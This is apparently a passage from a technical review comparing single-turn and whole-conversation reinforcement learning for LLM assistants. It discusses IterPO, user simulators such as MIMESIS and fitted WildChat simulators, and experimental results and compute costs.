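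Whole-conversation training can help even when the assistant's answers don't change what the user asks next. A student may work through a fixed list of questions, but if the third answer builds on the second, a poor second answer makes a good third one harder to write. REFUEL had its clearest lead over single-turn methods in a test of this kind, where the user's questions came in a fixed order.

Single-turn training also does as well as whole-conversation training if its score equals the long-run Q-value plus any amount that depends only on the state. A rater who follows the regret model of Knox and colleagues provides such a score. For the penalised objective, the Q-value must be the soft Q-value of the best policy, on the same scale as $\beta$. If a score only ranks the turns correctly, it identifies the best turn but gives the wrong Gibbs probabilities.

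The difficulty is getting a score that accounts for what later happens, but a learner can estimate one from completed conversations.

### A long-run score for single-turn training

*Iterative Policy Optimization* uses this equivalence as an algorithm, called IterPO. It suits companies that deploy a model for days or weeks, collect the conversations, and retrain before the next release. Each round has three steps:

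1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the history and the assistant's next turn. With enough data, its predictions approach $Q^{\pi}$, the expected outcome if $\pi$ continues the conversation.
3. Take the logged histories as prompts, sample new replies, and run ordinary single-turn GRPO with the predicted Q-value as the reward.

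The third step needs no user, real or simulated, because the Q-model estimates how each conversation would have ended.

The method relies on a classical result called the policy improvement theorem. If the new policy $\pi'$ chooses turns with at least as high an average Q-value as $\pi$ does in every state, then $\pi'$ does at least as well over whole conversations. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the proof rests on an identity like the one that Lang and colleagues used for win rates:

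$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}Q^{\pi}(s_h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q^{\pi}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the total is too. The proof is sound, but its assumptions reintroduce covariate shift, because the average is over states the *new* policy reaches, while the Q-model and GRPO both learn from states the old policy reached. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring exact Q-values and an improvement in every state.

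A second theorem allows for errors. Let $e_Q$ be the largest error in any predicted Q-value and $e_{\text{opt}}(s)$ the shortfall of the optimiser in state $s$. With discount factor $\gamma$ and a KL penalty towards the old policy,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi'}\Big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)-e_{\text{opt}}(s)-2e_Q\Big].$$

The experiments set $\beta$ to zero, which means the right-hand side cannot be positive, so the theorem limits how much worse the new policy can be but does not guarantee any gain. At the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.9, even with perfect optimisation, a Q-error of 0.01 allows a decline of 0.2, which is more than the largest improvement in the experiments.

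In the subscription example, the practical method could fail where the exact one succeeds. As with REFUEL, the first update discourages the question because the reference policy follows it up badly, and a policy that fully maximises the Q-value stops asking it. The same update improves the follow-up, so with exact Q-values the next round would switch to asking. But the deployed assistant never asks, so its logs can't show that asking has become worthwhile. *Iterative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that the logs need enough variety and suggests prompting the model to vary its style. The resulting logs need a correction, because they no longer show how $\pi$ itself would continue.

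In the experiments, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model played both sides of six negotiation games, but only one side learned. Training ran for four rounds of deployment and retraining, with 400 conversations logged in each. The reward came only with a deal and shrank by 10% per turn. A short-sighted version of GRPO went through the same rounds but counted only immediate rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of ignoring later turns. Scores are averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

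| Game | Untrained | Short-sighted GRPO | Multi-turn KTO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 ± 0.00 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.01 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.00 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
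| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |

IterPO scored highest in five games, but its lead over the short-sighted version is clear only in the joint project and fairly convincing in dividing books, hats and balls. The two nearly tied on selling an item, a negotiation over one price, and on camping supplies, where multi-turn KTO beat both. The larger gains came in games with several issues, where learning the other side's priorities early can lead to a better deal. When dividing books, hats and balls and when negotiating a job, the trained models used what their partners had revealed and conceded on issues that mattered less to them.

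The short-sighted baseline is weaker than most single-turn training. Its immediate reward is zero for any message that does not lead immediately to a deal, so a good opening question gets the same reward as a bad one. A human rater or a general reward model would give the good question at least some credit.

### When the simulated user is too helpful

Most whole-conversation methods replace the real user with a simulator during training. If the simulator is too cooperative, these methods can do worse than single-turn training. Suppose real users of the subscription assistant name the service only 40% of the time when asked, while simulated users do so 90% of the time. Asking for the service and then giving exact steps is worth 1.8 in simulation but 0.8 with real users. Without a KL penalty, training against the simulator makes the assistant always ask. Giving general instructions would have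 earned 1, and the rater who ignores later turns would have preferred that response.

Real simulators make errors of this size. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. Small open models without special training made the tasks too hard, reducing success to about 48%.

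Wang and colleagues bound the gap between simulated and real results with the method used to bound the effect of a policy change. Here the policy is the same in simulation and with real users, so any gap comes from the simulator. If conversations get one score at the end, the gap is at most $R$ times the sum of the simulator's errors at each turn, measured on real conversations. The bound depends on whether each kind of reply occurs as often as it would with real users, not on whether the simulated messages sound natural.

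### Assistants that differ only in their training user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the simulator matters to real people. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with multi-turn GRPO and changed only the simulated user. Every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

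- **Role-play.** A prompt tells the model to act as a user with a given goal.
- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and role-play supplies the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** This adds instructions to be impatient, to wander off topic or to type carelessly, and varies them between conversations.
- **Fitted simulator.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on what users wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

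Conversations had up to five assistant replies. Two judge models then scored each one from 0 to 10. The judges and the simulator knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it.

In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At every turn, the person picked the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

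| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but brought no detectable benefit with real people.

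The study supports the fitted simulator more strongly than long-run planning. Participants judged one reply at a time, in a conversation that both assistants had contributed to, so an early question that improved the fifth draft would have helped whichever assistant wrote that draft. Participants also tested only the simplest form of role-play, and only on writing.

For the other simulators, Suh and colleagues relied on automatic tests. In WildBench, the assistant writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and three new judge models check the replies against a list of requirements. The last column below gives scores from full conversations with a second fitted simulator, which was trained on users from a later period who were mostly talking to newer models.

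| Training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins against untrained | Score with the second fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.8 |
| Single-turn, real histories | 61.0% | 67.9% | 80.9 |

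Each step towards realism helped. Using a larger model for the role-play did not reliably help. A newer 32-billion-parameter model with personas raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Larger fitted simulators did better, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A larger model seems to get closer to real users only if it is trained on their messages.

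Training with the fitted simulator helped most in creative writing, where the share of requirements the assistant met was 12.9 percentage points higher than after training with plain role-play. The difference was not statistically significant for mathematics and programming.

### Whole conversations against real histories

The last row of the table is the most important comparison here. Its single-turn method used the same judges, scoring instructions and GRPO algorithm, but took its histories from real WildChat conversations and scored only the next reply. Because real users wrote the user messages in these histories, the method has no simulator error. It still has the covariate shift, because OpenAI's models wrote the earlier assistant messages, and the short-sighted verdict, because it scores only the next reply.

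On WildBench, the single-turn assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-play, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3%. In full conversations with each of five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-turn assistant. The best role-play assistant led the single-turn assistant only with two role-playing users, by at most a point, and trailed it by 4.1 points with the second fitted simulator.

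These tests favor different methods. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench closely matches single-turn training, since both use one reply to a real history. It cannot reward an earlier question that would have improved that history. The simulated conversations similarly resemble multi-turn training. People did not compare the single-turn assistant with the others, so the evidence for the advantage of whole-conversation training over real histories comes from simulated users and shows a gap of about two points.

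This experiment also changes two things at once: where the conversation histories come from and how much of the conversation each preference judgment covers. REFUEL's ablations tested these changes separately, and each gave a similar benefit. Training a single-turn method on its own conversations with the fitted simulator would have shown whether the same holds here.

### Calibrated and learned simulators

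Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on tasks with measurable outcomes. Their four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assistant tutored a simulated student in mathematics and edited documents for a simulated author. Single-turn training used logged histories. "Naive" interactive training used a seven-billion-parameter model prompted to role-play the user. "Calibrated" training first fine-tuned that simulator on example conversations. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

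| Training | Document overlap (BLEU) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Single-turn, logged histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Naive interactive | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Calibrated interactive | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

On document editing, naive interactive training made the assistant worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to simulated users who accept bad work or reveal the answer too early, which gives the assistant little incentive to find out what the user wants. Calibrating the simulator removed the damage, but the assistant then scored only 0.8 points above single-turn training, less than the variation between runs. On mathematics, calibrated training beat the single-turn method by 6.5 points. The naive simulator had already produced most of that gain, so realism mattered less for mathematics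 than for document editing.

The simulator was calibrated on example conversations in which a much larger Qwen3 model played the user, and the same model played the user in the final tests. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to train with users who resemble the test users, but not that calibration made the simulator more like a person.

Phan and colleagues used far more human data. Their nine-billion-parameter simulator, MIMESIS, first learned to predict people's messages from 21.2 million examples. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reproducing 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as judging answers by unstated standards, adding requirements late and refusing to answer clarifying questions. The last habit matters for an assistant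 that has to decide whether to ask such questions.

They then trained agents with multi-turn GRPO in interactive tasks, using either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, and tested each agent in eight environments with nine other models playing the user. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than those trained with GPT-5.5 across all nine models, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Giving the agent extra guidance based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1.

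This is good evidence that a smaller simulator fitted to people can be better to train with than a much stronger general model. However, all nine test users were simulated and the study had no single-turn baseline, so it supports Suh and colleagues' choice of simulator more than whole-conversation training itself.

### What each approach costs

Single-turn training on logs requires few resources because nobody has to continue the conversation. Other methods need new user messages, more copies of large models in memory, or both.

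| Method | User messages needed for training | What the judge or outcome scores | Main models besides the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn on logged histories | Existing ones only | Each sampled reply | Judge or reward model |
| Multi-turn GRPO | New ones throughout each conversation | Each finished conversation | Simulator and judge |
| REFUEL | New ones, including a second ending | Both endings | Simulator and reward model |
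| PPO with a critic | New ones throughout each conversation | Each finished conversation | Simulator, judge and critic |
| IterPO | Real ones, collected between rounds | Each logged conversation | Q-model |

One training run by Suh and colleagues took about three days on eight A100 processors, or roughly 600 GPU-hours. It produced about 96,000 conversations, and two judges scored each one, for about 192,000 judge calls. Two of the processors updated the assistant, two ran the simulator and four ran the judges. Single-turn training would not have needed the two simulator processors and would have generated one reply per attempt instead of up to five, but it would still have needed the judges. Multi-turn training needs fewer judge calls per reply because one score covers several replies, but this makes it harder to attribute the score to any one reply.

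Fitting a simulator takes extra compute, but a developer can reuse the simulator across many training runs. The 14-billion-parameter simulator took 120 GPU-hours to fit, a fifth of the compute for one training run, and the 32-billion-parameter one took 260. The first stage of MIMESIS alone took about 3,700 GPU-hours (4.8 days on 32 GPUs). Developers also need human conversations to fit the simulator, and these may not exist for a new product or a specialised task. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator would not transfer easily to τ-bench, where the user has to follow long instructions and work with tools.

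IterPO used only 1,600 conversations over its four rounds and ran no simulator while training. In deployment, its main drawback would be slow training, because each round has to wait for real conversations to finish. Any bad policy it tried would also affect real users. The method suits a service with many users and a clear outcome, such as a completed purchase, better than one where success takes months to appear or no one records it.

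Even a well-fitted simulator can become less accurate during training. It learned from people's responses to older assistants, and the new assistant may lead conversations into states those people never saw. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real partial conversation and simulating only the next few turns, which gives errors fewer turns to accumulate. In the subscription example, one simulated user message would show whether the question helped. The real part of the history would still contain another assistant's turns, so some covariate shift would remain, and strategies that take longer to help would look worthless. Collecting fresh human conversations with the new assistant and refitting the simulator would address both problems, but would require the human data that simulation was meant to save.
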